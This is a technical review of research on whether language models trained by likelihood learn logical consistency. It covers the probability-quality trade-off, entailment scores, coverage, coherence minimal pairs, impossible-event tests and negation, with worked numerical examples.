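Preference training changes what a text's probability means. *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (Tan, Valvoda and colleagues, 2024) derives a trade-off between a text's quality and its probability. Quality is the score r(y) from a reward model, and probability is p(y), the probability the model gave the text before preference training, not the probability it gives the text afterward.

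The ideal result of this training is a model q that reweights the old one by the reward:

q(y) = p(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z makes the probabilities sum to one, and β controls how closely the new model stays to the old one. Taking logarithms gives

log q(y) = log p(y) + r(y)/β − log Z

In a large collection of texts sampled from q, the average of −log q(y) is close to the entropy of q, which we can call H. Therefore

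average log p + (average reward)/β ≈ log Z − H

The right-hand side is a constant. If it is −60 and β is 1, a collection with an average log p of −70 must have an average reward of about 10, and one with an average log p of −65 must have an average reward of about 5.

Tan and colleagues tested this on a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 trained to be helpful. They generated 2,000 texts with each of 25 decoding settings. Log p and reward had a rank correlation of 0.38 across individual texts, but the correlation was −0.93 across the averages of collections. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship changes direction when the data are grouped.

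The reversal must come from differences between the 25 settings. Averages over independent samples from one setting have the same correlation as the individual samples, so the constant sum alone would not turn a positive correlation into a negative one. Higher temperatures gave collections with a lower average log p and a higher average reward, and this difference dominated the correlation when all the settings were pooled.

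Within a single setting, then, the more probable texts still earned higher rewards on average. The negative correlation applies to comparisons between settings, where text from a preference-trained model can be less probable under the original base model and still earn a higher reward. The reward measured helpfulness, so neither correlation shows whether the more probable texts were more consistent.

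### Contradictions without a search

Decoding cannot explain the dialogue measurements, because Li and colleagues and Kim and colleagues supplied the sentences to be scored and did not search for any. Mass splitting affects how to interpret their rankings, but it concerns what the probabilities mean, not how a program turns them into text.

Mode-seeking also typically produces text that is useless but not contradictory, such as an empty translation or a university's name repeated 50 times. The clearest inconsistencies in Holtzman and colleagues' examples come from sampling. Plain sampling turned the unicorns into cattle and their valley into a remote desert. A continuation of a report about stranded whales, produced by nucleus sampling, seemed to confuse the whales with birds.

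Cutting off improbable tokens does little to prevent contradictions, because a contradictory word is often probable enough to survive the cutoff. In Kim and colleagues' example, "brown" had a probability of almost 6 percent as the hair color of a speaker whose persona is blonde. Nucleus sampling at 95 percent discards tokens with a combined probability of at most 5 percent, so it could not have excluded "brown".

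Even a low rate of contradiction adds up. If each new sentence has a probability c of contradicting something earlier, independently of the others, the probability of at least one contradiction in n sentences is

1 − (1 − c)ⁿ

With c at 1 percent, the probability of a contradiction is about 10 percent for 10 sentences and 63 percent for 100. To keep it below 5 percent for 100 sentences, c would have to be below about 1 in 2,000. Real contradictions may cluster in a few texts, which would reduce the number of texts that contain one. But c probably rises as a text gets longer, because each new sentence has more earlier statements to conflict with. If every pair of sentences has a 1 in 10,000 chance of conflicting, the probability of a contradiction is 39 percent for 100 sentences and 86 percent for 200.

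Contradictions of this kind resemble the spelling mistakes in Yoshida and colleagues' stories, and favoring probable text would reduce them. Suppose that each sentence contains one choice between a consistent option, which the model gives a probability of 99 percent, and a contradictory one, which it gives 1 percent. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 lowers the probability of the contradictory option to about 0.01 percent, and the probability of at least one contradiction in 100 sentences from 63 percent to 1 percent.

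The same adjustment increases a contradiction's advantage when the contradiction is already more probable than the consistent sentence. After the speaker says "I do not like running", Li and colleagues' model gave "I love running" almost twice the probability of "I despise running". Squaring both probabilities raises that ratio to about 3.6 to 1.

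## The view that likelihood does teach consistency

Sharpening a model's probabilities helps only if the model already favors the consistent sentence. The argument for likelihood training is that a good enough model usually will. What people say next depends on what they have just said and what it means, so a model must track meaning to some extent to predict their next sentence well. On this account, the models in the dialogue experiments hadn't learned enough.

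### What two cats imply

*Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu et al., 2024) illustrates the argument with three continuations of "I have two cats". People are unlikely to add "I don't have a cat", which is a contradiction, or "I have a cat", which is consistent but tells the listener nothing new. "One is orange" is a natural continuation because it is both consistent and informative. Word overlap would favor the first two, so a model that gets these frequencies right must be sensitive to something like the logical relations between the sentences.

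The linguist Zellig Harris argued in 1954 that patterns of which sentences occur together could serve as data for a theory of meaning. Critics reply that understanding requires knowing what speakers intend, which their text does not contain. But a model's probabilities could separate consistent from contradictory text whether or not the model understands the text.

A theorem from 2022, which Merrill and colleagues restate and test, makes the argument exact. It concerns idealized speakers who follow Grice's principle perfectly. Having said x, a speaker with beliefs w says y with probability

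p(y | x, w) ∝ exp(i(y | x, w) − c(y))

Here i is the information y gives a listener who has already heard x. It is zero if y follows from x, and negative if y is false. The cost c is higher for long or complex sentences. The probability of a whole text is an average over speakers with different beliefs.

The theorem gives a score for whether x entails y:

score = log p(x, y) − log p(x, end) − log p(y, y) + log p(y, end)

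The first term is the log-probability of a text that begins with x and then y, and the second is that of a text that stops after x. Their difference measures how likely y is to follow x, relative to the text stopping there. The last two terms subtract the same quantity for y after itself, where the repetition adds nothing. If y is exactly as redundant after x as after itself, the score is zero and x entails y.

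To see the score at work, take a speaker with fixed beliefs, and suppose that every sentence costs 8 nats and stopping costs 2. The information values below are invented:

| Sentence after "I have two cats" | Information | After x, relative to stopping | After itself, relative to stopping | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I have a cat" | 0 | −6 | −6 | 0 |
| "One is orange" | 5 | −1 | −6 | 5 |
| "I don't have a cat" | −20 | −26 | −6 | −20 |

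Because y appears in both halves of the score, its own probability cancels out. The score therefore does not rank "I love running" higher just because people say it often, as perplexity would.

A perfect model of such speakers would therefore contain the information needed to tell which sentences follow from which, and also which contradict each other, since x contradicts y exactly when x entails the denial of y. But the theorem has an exception, which Merrill and colleagues take from a later erratum. The score can also be near zero when x and y almost contradict each other, so that both could be true only in unlikely circumstances. "I am seven feet tall" and "I ride racehorses for a living" might be such a pair.

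Real models may also estimate the third term, p(y, y), badly. People rarely say the same sentence twice in a row, so errors in this term hardly affect the average loss, and training does little to correct them. Merrill and colleagues suspect that transformers overestimate the term because they tend to copy from the context.

### The sign was reversed

Earlier work had shown that the score could detect entailment in simple models of artificial text, generated by a program that simulated the idealized speakers. Merrill and colleagues tested it on natural sentences with twelve models, from the smallest GPT-2 to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. They used four large collections of labelled sentence pairs and combined the neutral and contradictory pairs into one class. They measured success by the chance that a random pair from one class scores higher than a random pair from the other, so guessing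 gives 50 percent.

The score separated entailment from the rest better than chance and better than a baseline that used only sentence length. Models that predicted ordinary web text better also did better on this test. But entailed sentences scored higher than the others, while the theorem predicts that they score lower. This was still true when the researchers left out contradictions and compared only entailed and neutral sentences. The theory already predicts that contradictions score below entailed sentences, so the only unexpected result is how people treat redundant sentences.

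Merrill and colleagues also wrote sets of sentences that test one construction at a time, and here the direction varied:

| Construction | First sentence | Follows | Does not follow | Better direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connectives | "I saw James" | "I saw James or Olivia" | "I saw James and Olivia" | as in the theorem |
| Numbers | "At least two of the crops failed" | "At least one of the crops failed" | "At least three of the crops failed" | mostly as in the theorem |
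| Quantifiers | "All of the crops failed" | "Some of the crops failed" | "None of the crops failed" | reversed |
| Passives | "Olivia saw Mia" | "Mia was seen" | "Olivia was seen" | reversed |
| Datives | "Liam baked Noah a cake" | "Liam baked a cake" | "Liam baked Noah" | reversed |

The quantifier sentences are the most relevant to contradictions, because "None of the crops failed" contradicts the first sentence and differs from the consistent option by one word. The models tended to score the consistent option higher, as the likelihood view predicts. For the large collections, Merrill and colleagues don't separately compare contradictory sentences with neutral ones, the comparison on which Li and colleagues' model did worst.

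In the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, the score's accuracy rose throughout training, with a sharp jump on three of the four collections after about 1 billion tokens, or only about 500 training steps. A model is unlikely to have learned much logic by then, so the jump may reflect something simpler, such as a preference for sentences on the same topic. Entailed sentences usually stay on topic, and a length-based baseline does not control for this.

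### People repeat themselves

Merrill and colleagues' own explanation is that real people are more redundant than the theorem allows. They took runs of six sentences from six sources and looked for cases where the first five entail the sixth. Two classifiers had to agree on each case, and the researchers then removed mistakes by hand. Entailed sentences made up 0.24 percent of the Wikipedia sample, 0.27 percent for books, 0.38 percent for Reuters news, 0.50 percent for Yelp reviews, 0.82 percent for Yahoo! Answers and 1.88 percent for Multi-News, another news collection.

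These rates are low, but the idealized speakers would be redundant far less often. Suppose that for every entailed sentence, the speaker could have chosen one of the same length that conveys 10 nats of information. This is cautious, because Claude Shannon's lower estimate for English is about 0.4 nats per character, or 12 nats for a 30-character sentence. The speaker would then choose the entailed sentence at most once in about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times. The measured rates are roughly 50 to 400 times higher.

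About 44 percent of the entailed sentences repeated an earlier statement, often for emphasis. One reviewer complains that a beer came with a lemon in it and adds, "Not an orange- a lemon." Another 36 percent were summaries or conclusions, as when a reviewer describes watery oysters at length and then says they were fairly disappointed.

Entailed sentences can score higher than neutral ones even though nearly everything people write is neutral. Mass splitting offers one explanation. If 1 percent of continuations are entailed and take 100 forms, while the other 99 percent are neutral and take a million forms, each entailed sentence has a probability of 0.01 percent and each neutral one about 0.0001 percent. Each entailed sentence is then about 100 times as probable as each neutral one.

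One of the two reasons for redundancy that Merrill and colleagues examined is that people might repeat themselves in case the listener missed something. The researchers derived a version of the score that corrects for this by repeating the first sentence several times. The corrected score still ran opposite to the direction the theorem predicts. It was more accurate than the original, but inserting blank spaces instead of repetitions helped nearly as much, so the gain probably came from the extra computation the model does on a longer input.

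Their preferred reason is that an explanation makes its conclusion easier to take in. To represent this, they let the cost of y depend on x and write Δ(x, y) for the amount by which x reduces it:

score = (score in the original theory) + Δ(x, y) − Δ(y, y)

If x entails y, it often explains y too, so Δ(x, y) can be large enough to reverse the sign. Irrelevant material in the premise should weaken this effect, so the researchers inserted sentences such as "James lives in Tokyo" between "Olivia lives in Paris" and "Olivia lives in France". The score fell in all the largest models, as predicted, but results for smaller models were inconsistent. The account also doesn't fully explain why connectives and numbers behave differently. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that systematic errors in the models' probabilities could have caused the reversal.

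The experiment supports the weaker half of the argument, that the probabilities of ordinary likelihood-trained models carry information about entailment and that better models' probabilities carry more of it. But nobody could have used the theory alone to extract that information correctly, because the theory makes wrong assumptions about how people write.

### Why better prediction might require consistency

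According to the scaling argument, a model that has mastered grammar and topic can improve further only through memory and reasoning, which is a reason to expect more progress. Branwen's *The Scaling Hypothesis* explains how training might produce that progress. It describes a network as a collection of competing partial solutions, where shallow ones dominate at first because they are easy to learn. A network can probably memorize tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general method for addition would need. But it can't memorize every sum on the internet, so with enough data the general method takes less space than memorizing.

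The same could happen with contradictions. In a large dataset, "not" matters in too many sentences for a model to memorize them one by one, so tracking negation eventually becomes more efficient.

Michaud and colleagues propose that models learn skills in order of how often those skills are useful. They add that a single skill can appear suddenly while the average loss falls smoothly. *Whence the Fractals in our Stars* (2026) similarly attributes the smooth curves more to the increasingly rare features of natural data than to the design of the networks. These accounts imply that models will eventually learn consistency, but they don't predict when.

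*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) offers a more testable version. It predicts how quickly the loss falls with more data from two measurable properties of text: how much the uncertainty about the next token shrinks as the context gets longer, and how quickly the correlation between tokens fades with distance. The predictions closely matched the learning curves of GPT-2 and LLaMA-style models trained on short stories and on Wikipedia text. Models therefore gain from distant context when they have enough data. They can do so by remembering what a speaker said earlier or by remembering names and topics, and the two statistics don't distinguish between these.

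In a small experiment, models trained with only the next-token loss learned to distinguish correct statements from incorrect ones. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained tiny transformers on pairs of statements, such as a country's capital followed by a person's nationality. In each pair, either both answers were correct or both were random. The models first memorized the facts. Much later, they learned to represent whether the first answer was correct and used this to adjust their confidence in the second.

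If a fraction ρ of the pairs is correct and there are many possible answers, knowing which kind of pair it is lowers the loss on the second answer by

−ρ ln ρ − (1 − ρ) ln(1 − ρ)

The saving is 0.69 nats when half of the pairs are correct, but only 0.056 nats when 99 percent are, which was the main setting in the experiments. That small saving was still available in every four-token example, whereas a contradiction may depend on one token in a thousand.

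Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that real text offers the same incentive because false statements cluster. In a set of news articles, 2.09 percent of event mentions were labelled as events that certainly did not happen. Both mentions had this label in 0.09 percent of pairs from the same article, about twice the rate expected by chance. This is only indirect evidence that false statements cluster, because an article can truthfully report that something did not happen.

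### How much a tiny loss matters

In both the scaling argument and the earlier calculation about decisive tokens, consistency reduces the loss per token very little. The two lead to different conclusions about whether that reduction is enough for training to teach consistency.

*larger language models may disappoint you*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the pessimistic case, in which most of the abilities people care about depend on the last small reduction in loss toward the entropy of text. That reduction would be so small that measuring it would take vastly larger test sets. More data and computing power would still produce those abilities eventually, but the increase needed might be impossible. A smooth loss curve can't rule this out, because it shows how fast the loss falls, not which abilities come with each reduction.

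A tiny reduction in loss can greatly improve a long text. *How scaling changes model behavior*, from the AI newsletter Interconnects, gives the example of a process with 1,000 steps. If each step succeeds 99.9 percent of the time, the process succeeds 37 percent of the time. At 99.99 percent per step, it succeeds 90 percent of the time. This improvement lowers the total loss by only ln(0.90/0.37), or about 0.9 nats. If each step takes 50 tokens, that is less than 0.00002 nats per token.

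The small share of the loss also matters less when a model trains on a lot of data. If one token in 1,000 is decisive, a trillion tokens of text contain a billion decisive ones. These examples vary, and the model has to learn what they have in common, but there are enough of them to cover ordinary contradictions about pets or jobs. A shortage is more plausible for contradictions between distant parts of a long document, or ones that take several steps of reasoning to notice. The scaling argument is therefore a convincing reason to expect consistency to improve with scale, but measuring how fast it improves requires controlled tests of actual models.

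### Coverage instead of ranking

Developers rarely use a base model as it is, so it may not matter much whether the consistent reply ranks first. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) ask instead whether the model gives good replies enough probability for later methods, such as best-of-N sampling, to find them. Best-of-N sampling draws N replies and keeps the one that scores highest on a quality measure.

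With p for the distribution of the data and q for the model, they define

Cov_N = the probability, over prompts x and replies y drawn from p, that p(y | x) / q(y | x) ≥ N

Coverage is the share of human replies to which the model gives a probability at least N times too low, so a lower value is better, despite the name. KL divergence is the average, over human replies, of the logarithm of the same ratio, which is the reply's true probability divided by the model's. It therefore depends on how much the model underestimates each reply, while coverage depends only on whether it does so by at least a factor of N.

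The two can disagree about which model is better. Suppose that each prompt has exactly one consistent reply, which people always give:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the consistent reply | 15% on every prompt | 100% on nine prompts in ten, 0.01% on the tenth |
| Average loss per reply | 1.90 nats | 0.92 nats |
| Consistent in one sample | 15% | 90% |
| Consistent reply among 100 samples | almost 100% | 90.1% |
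| Cov₁₀₀ | 0 | 10% |

Model B has the lower loss and is much better with only one attempt. With 100 attempts and a reliable way to choose among them, model A is better, because model B gives almost no probability to the right reply for a tenth of the prompts.

Chen and colleagues observed a disagreement like this when they trained models to reason about graphs. The divergence fell steadily during training, but coverage sometimes got worse. Coverage predicted best-of-N success better than the divergence did when N was large, and about equally well when N was small.

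A low divergence does guarantee some coverage, through the inequality

Cov_N ≤ KL(p ‖ q) / ln(N/e)

But this guarantee is almost useless for long replies, because the divergence of a whole reply tends to grow with its length. If the divergence is 10 nats, N must be e¹⁰¹, or about 10⁴⁴ samples, to guarantee that the model misses no more than 10 percent of replies. In the graph experiments, the divergence at the end of training grew in proportion to length, but coverage did not get worse as length increased.

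For example, suppose one person in 1,000 gives a certain answer, and a model learns from 500 people. There is a 61 percent chance that none of them gives it, in which case maximum likelihood assigns it zero probability. The divergence is then infinite, even though the model misses only 0.1 percent of human answers.

Chen and colleagues prove that maximum likelihood leads to good coverage more generally, with a bound that has no explicit dependence on length. Suppose a model gives 500 of the 10,000 replies in a training set at most a hundredth of their true probability. Compared with the true distribution, it loses at least ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, on each of those replies, for a total of at least about 2,300 nats. It can make up for this only by fitting accidental patterns in the other 9,500 replies, and it can't gain that much unless the model class is very flexible. Maximum likelihood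 would therefore select the true distribution over this model, if the model class contains the true distribution.

This changes how we should interpret Rohatgi and colleagues' example of error amplification, in which likelihood training rejected the model that made fewer errors. The rejected model gave the correct reply to the rare prompts a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, so no realistic number of samples would include it. The chosen model gave the correct reply a probability of at least 80 percent on every prompt, so with five samples and a reliable checker it would fail on only about 0.007 percent of prompts. The heavy penalty for missing text therefore led training to choose a model that makes more errors when sampled once but is a better starting point for sampling with a checker.

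### What coverage requires

The theorem compares the model with its training data, so it is useful only if the data already contain good replies. Chen and colleagues assume that good replies have at least some minimum probability in the data. If 10 percent of human replies to a prompt are good and the model misses 0.5 percent of all human replies, then at worst it misses 5 percent of the good ones. The assumption may fail for problems that hardly anyone can solve, but it is much safer for consistency, because people usually don't contradict what they just said.

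The main theorem also assumes that some model in the class matches the human distribution exactly, and that training finds the best fit to the data. Chen and colleagues show that stochastic gradient descent, the basic procedure for adjusting a model in small steps, can fall short of that best fit. In a simplified type of model, they find that the trained model's coverage can get worse as replies get longer. Rescaling each step removes that problem, and they speculate that Adam, which is widely used to train language models, may have a similar benefit.

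The definition is too strict in one respect, because it treats every wording as a separate reply. A model that gives little probability to "I despise running" counts as missing that reply even if it readily produces "I hate running". Chen and colleagues describe a weaker requirement for reasoning problems, in which the model must cover the right answer but not every route to it. The equivalent for dialogue would be to cover a consistent meaning, whatever the wording.

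By that standard, the dialogue experiments reveal little about whether the models could have become consistent. Suppose a model gives consistent replies a combined probability of only 30 percent, and its most probable single reply is a contradiction. Ten samples will still include at least one consistent reply 97 percent of the time. Coverage makes consistent replies available, but something still has to identify them, either a checker that chooses among samples or a reward that raises their probability in post-training.

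Long texts are harder to fix this way. At a contradiction rate of 1 percent per sentence, a few samples are enough to find a consistent text of 100 sentences, but only about one 1,000-sentence text in 23,000 is free of contradictions. Choosing after every sentence takes far less computation. If a reliable checker picks between two independently sampled candidates for each sentence, both are contradictory only once in 10,000 sentences, and 90 percent of 1,000-sentence texts are consistent.

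## Do probabilities separate consistent from inconsistent text in controlled comparisons?

A checker is less necessary if the model already assigns higher probability to the consistent sentence. Researchers test this with minimal pairs, as they do for grammar. *Is Incoherence Surprising?* (2021) extended the method to passages of several sentences. It compared coherent texts with versions altered to be incoherent and counted how often the altered version had the higher average surprisal (negative log-probability).

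A pair can keep the sentence y and change the context x, or keep the context and change the sentence:

changed context: log q(y | x₁) − log q(y | x₂)

changed sentence: log q(y₁ | x) − log q(y₂ | x)

Comparing the probability of "I love running" with and without the earlier "not" controls for how common the sentence is in general, because only the context changes. When a comparison changes the sentence itself, one version can score higher just because it is more common or closer to the topic.

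### One sentence after two stories

De Langis, Öncel and colleagues (2025), in *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian*, changed the context of a target sentence, using 25 pairs of short stories. The two stories in a pair differ only in a passage before that sentence. In one pair, Tim dresses in old faded jeans in the target sentence, which conflicts with the story only if the earlier passage has him going to a formal restaurant. Psychologists had written 18 of the pairs for research on reading, and De Langis's team wrote the other seven with help from the AI model Claude.

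All six models gave the target sentence a higher average perplexity in the incoherent stories. The table shows how accurately perplexity separated the two versions (guessing would give 50 percent) and how coherent the models said the stories were, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Model | Accuracy of perplexity | Rating of coherent stories | Rating of incoherent stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 88.0% | 6.26 | 6.03 |
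| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 88.0% | 6.47 | 4.61 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 68.9% | 6.63 | 6.61 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 83.0% | 6.21 | 5.53 |
| R1-Distill-Llama, 8 billion | 84.5% | 6.17 | 5.97 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 77.2% | 6.17 | 5.00 |

Three of the models rated the incoherent stories less than a quarter of a point lower than the coherent ones, although perplexity separated the versions fairly well. The comparison favors perplexity, because the researchers computed it only on the sentence where they knew the conflict occurred, whereas a model rating a story had to find the conflict itself.

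The information may also become harder to use as the story goes on. A probe of the models' internal states identified the incoherent version with 80 to 96 percent accuracy at the end of the target sentence, but only 60 to 82 percent at the end of the story. De Langis and colleagues point out that the information could still be stored at the earlier position, where the models can retrieve it.

When Kauf and colleagues asked models directly about plausibility, the answers depended heavily on the wording of the question. An instruction-tuned Mistral model chose the more plausible of two sentences 84 percent of the time with one prompt and 50 percent with another. Its probabilities favored the plausible sentence 73 percent of the time. For the two other model families they tested, every prompt gave results at chance, while the probabilities did much better.

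### Settings, characters and surprises

In ten of de Langis and colleagues' stories, an event violates the setting, as with Tim's jeans. In the other 15, a character acts against an established trait, as when Mary, a vegetarian, orders a cheeseburger. Perplexity rose more for setting violations than for trait violations. The researchers take this as a sign that the models rely more on knowledge of the world than on what the story has established. They found no such asymmetry in people, who read the target sentence in about the same time in both kinds of story (1.97 and 1.91 seconds). But those averages combine coherent and incoherent versions, so they don't show how much each kind of conflict slowed readers.

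Most of the asymmetry between trait and setting violations comes from measuring the rise in perplexity as a difference instead of a ratio. In the 18 original pairs, a violated trait raised the 70-billion-parameter Llama's average perplexity from 6.3 to 11.7, and a violated setting raised it from 16.0 to 31.3. The second increase is almost three times as large, but perplexity roughly doubled in both cases, which means the loss rose by 0.62 nats per token for traits and 0.67 for settings. Across the six models, the ratio was between about 1.5 and 2.2 for both kinds of conflict. The target sentences in the setting stories were harder to predict with or without the violation. The probes also did better on violated settings, so there may still be a real difference, but it is probably smaller than it looks from the raw perplexities.

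De Langis and colleagues warn that unexpectedness, rather than incoherence, could explain their results. A vegetarian who orders a cheeseburger is surprising, but vegetarians sometimes lapse, and good stories often depend on surprises. Separating the two explanations would require a third version of each story in which the target sentence is equally unexpected but coherent. The study also has few pairs and no base models, so it can't show how much of the effect comes from likelihood training alone.

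### Which tokens to score

The result can depend on which tokens are scored. In a second experiment, Kauf and colleagues compared the probability of sentences such as "The girl had a little beak and a bright yellow tail" in two contexts. In this example, one context is a sentence about the girl dressing up as a canary, and the other only calls a child cute. The six models, three base models and their instruction-tuned versions, gave the key word, such as "beak," a higher probability after the context that explained it in 90 to 99 percent of the 100 cases. They gave the whole sentence a higher probability after that context in only 76 to 84 percent.

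This happens because the models adjust after the surprising word. Once "beak" has appeared, a yellow tail is no longer strange, and the models sometimes gave the later words more probability in the unhelpful context than in the helpful one. Suppose that, without the costume, "beak" loses 3 nats of log probability but each of the six tokens after it, counting the full stop, gains 0.5 nats. The whole sentence then has the same probability in both contexts, even though the word that didn't fit became much less probable.

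Li and colleagues computed perplexity over whole replies, so their scores could have hidden some sensitivity in this way. Scoring only the decisive word avoids the problem but requires knowing in advance which word it is.

### Holding the earlier words constant

In de Langis and colleagues' stories, the two contexts contain different words. A passage about a vegetarian could make "cheeseburger" less probable just because the words rarely occur together, even if the model has not kept track of who is vegetarian. *When Context Misleads* (Takmaz, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on short Dutch stories that control for this.

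Their stories depend on words like "again", which refers back to an earlier event. In one example, Megan finds a bowl of fruit in a hotel lobby, and the story ends with her eating an apple again the next morning. The table gives the average surprisal of the object ("an apple" in this example) for two of the models, across 36 sets of stories with this structure. It is in bits, so one more bit means half the probability:

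| What Megan did earlier | Does "again" fit? | GPT-Neo, 125 million parameters | GEITje, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ate a yellow apple but not a green apple | yes | 5.6 | 3.6 |
| ate a yellow apple but not a green pear | yes | 7.1 | 4.7 |
| ate a yellow pear but not a green apple | no | 8.1 | 8.5 |
| ate a yellow pear but not a green pear | no | 13.3 | 17.4 |

The two middle rows are the best-controlled comparison because both stories mention one apple and one pear and differ only in which fruit she ate. For the larger model, "an apple" was 3.9 bits more surprising when she had eaten the pear, or less than one-fourteenth as probable. For the smaller model, the gap was 0.9 bits, a less than twofold difference in probability.

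A second set of stories had two characters, such as a manager who ate a pear and an assistant who ate an apple, and ended with the manager eating an apple "again". The difference was 3.6 bits for the larger model and 0.1 bits for the smaller one. The larger model therefore used information about who did what, while the smaller one's probabilities depended mostly on whether the word had appeared. The two models also differ in design and training data, so size may not fully explain the result.

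Word overlap still had the larger effect in both models. In the two incoherent stories about Megan, mentioning an apple she did not eat lowered the larger model's surprisal for "an apple" by 8.9 bits, more than twice the effect of which fruit she ate. This supports Li and colleagues' suspicion that shared words help contradictions score well.

Human readers make a similar mistake. In earlier eye-tracking experiments with these stories, people read the incoherent sentence more easily if the text had mentioned the matching fruit. The conflict is also slightly weaker than a contradiction, since Megan could have eaten an apple on another occasion.

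### Impossible events that stay on topic

Models have done much worse on tests that change the sentence. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models give possible events more probability than impossible ones. Each comparison used at least 35 base models and 154 English pairs, plus 57 Mandarin pairs for the models trained on Mandarin.

Possible events are usually also more typical than impossible ones, and the words that describe them are usually more closely related to the context. To separate these three properties, Michaelov and colleagues compared different endings for the same sentence. For "The cure for the disease was discovered by the …", the possible endings were "doctor" (typical and related), "patient" (atypical but related) and "guest" (atypical and unrelated). The impossible endings were "medication" (related) and "stamp" (unrelated).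 The table shows how often the models gave the possible ending more probability, from the worst model to the best:

| Possible ending | Against "medication" | Against "stamp" |
|---|---|---|
| "doctor" | 86–98% | 96–100% |
| "patient" | 69–79% | 87–99% |
| "guest" | 17–43% | 68–85% |

The models did well when the possible event was typical. When it was atypical but the two endings were equally related or unrelated to the context, they gave the possible ending the higher probability in 68 to 85 percent of pairs. But when only the impossible ending was related, every model did worse than chance in English, and none did better than chance in Mandarin (22 to 50 percent). For example, the models tended to give a higher probability to a car being given a parking ticket by "the brake" than by "the explorer".

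Both possibility and relatedness therefore raise a sentence's probability, but relatedness usually has a larger effect in these sentences. In a statistical analysis of the English pairs, the frequency, typicality and relatedness of both words each had a separate effect on whether the model ranked the pair correctly.

Larger models and longer training did not solve the problem. Michaelov and colleagues tested ten Pythia models, with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, at 20 points during training. The 6.9-billion-parameter model began near chance. By the end of training, it preferred words like "doctor" to words like "medication" in 93 percent of pairs, but it preferred words like "guest" to words like "medication" in only 28 percent, down from 47 percent. Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters scored 17 percent on the second kind of pair, while the older Gemma with 7 billion scored 41 percent.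 Michaelov and colleagues suggest that the problem may get worse as models train on more data.

Likelihood training does little to make models rank these sentences correctly. Hardly anyone writes that a guest discovered a cure, or that a medication did, so swapping the two probabilities would hardly change the loss. A model could therefore keep getting better at predicting real text without getting better at this test, which means the results don't necessarily contradict the argument that better prediction eventually requires better reasoning. They also don't rule out improvement in much larger models, since the largest one tested had 14 billion parameters.

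### Degrees of impossibility

Models did much better on another test that changed the ending. *Shades of Zero* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) has 70 sets of phrases with four kinds of ending. For example, "baking a cake inside" ends with "an oven" (probable), "an airfryer" (improbable), "a freezer" (impossible) or "a sigh" (inconceivable, because it would make no sense in any imaginable world). Average surprisal rose in that order in all five neural models tested, from the smallest GPT-2 to a Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters.

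Word frequency can't explain this, since the inconceivable endings were on average the most common phrases of the four categories. A model based on how often word sequences occur in 2.6 trillion tokens of text did not separate the categories. In OLMo, a 7-billion-parameter model, the difference between improbable and impossible endings appeared later in training than the other differences.

These results are compatible with Michaelov and colleagues' because Hu and colleagues did not make the impossible endings more related to the phrase than the possible ones. Many of their improbable endings are closely related to the phrase, such as washing your hair with detergent, while the impossible version uses a rainbow. This resembles the comparison between "patient" and "stamp", on which Michaelov and colleagues' models also did well. The order of the averages also doesn't show how often a model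 got an individual set wrong. The categories are not always clear to people, either. When 149 participants sorted the phrases, they agreed with the intended label for 55 percent of the improbable ones and 63 percent of the impossible ones.

Reversing the roles in a sentence controls for relatedness better, because both versions contain the same words. The models Kauf and colleagues tested gave sentences like "The teacher bought the laptop" more probability than impossible reversals like "The laptop bought the teacher" in 93 to 97 percent of pairs. When the reversed event was only unlikely, as in "The boy tutored the nanny," the figure fell to 71 to 82 percent, compared with 95 percent for people.

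Probabilities may also understate what a model has learned about what is possible. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) found directions in models' internal states that separate possible, impossible and nonsensical sentences more reliably than earlier work had suggested. These directions appeared in a consistent order as training continued and model size increased.

### Negation

Many contradictions depend on the word "not", and researchers have long suspected that language models are too insensitive to it. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) cites evidence of this going back to 2020. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested eight newer models, including the commercial models GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. They asked ordinary questions, such as "What is the capital of Spain?", and then negated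 versions, such as "What is not the capital of Spain?"

When a model had first answered a question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated version 37 to 71 percent of the time, depending on the model. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 52 percent of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 40 percent. The rate fell with size in the Gemma 3 family, from 61 percent with 4 billion parameters to 53 percent with 12 billion and 37 percent with 27 billion. When models did change their answer, the new one was nearly always of the right kind, such as another city when the question asked for a city.

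Models repeated their original answer more often when they had been more confident in it. We should expect this if "not" lowers the odds of the original answer by a limited amount. Suppose "Madrid" starts 8 nats ahead of "Paris" and the negation reduces that lead by 6. The odds in favor of "Madrid" fall by a factor of about 400, but it remains the answer because it is still 2 nats ahead. If it had started only 4 nats ahead, the same reduction would have changed the answer.

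Yoon and colleagues' study of the models' internal states supports this explanation. They found a direction in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 that represents the negation. Subtracting it restored the original answer in up to 49 percent of the cases where the model had correctly changed it. They conclude that models suppress the original answer and promote a favored alternative, and fail when the suppression is too weak or the favored answer is the original one.

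Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *How Language Models Process Negation* that suppression also occurs in Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, but that these models rely more on building a representation of the whole negated phrase, so that "not gas" promotes liquids and solids. They attribute wrong answers to attention in the late layers, which favors simple shortcuts. Disabling the parts responsible greatly improved accuracy. Both studies imply that the negation affects the model internally even when the answer does not reflect it.

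Yoon and colleagues' results do not directly measure how often models contradict themselves. People rarely ask "What is not the capital of Spain?", and a model might reasonably treat the question as a mistake. The researchers also judged generated answers from post-trained models. Kauf and colleagues note that access to the probabilities of new commercial models is becoming more restricted, which makes similar tests of those probabilities difficult.

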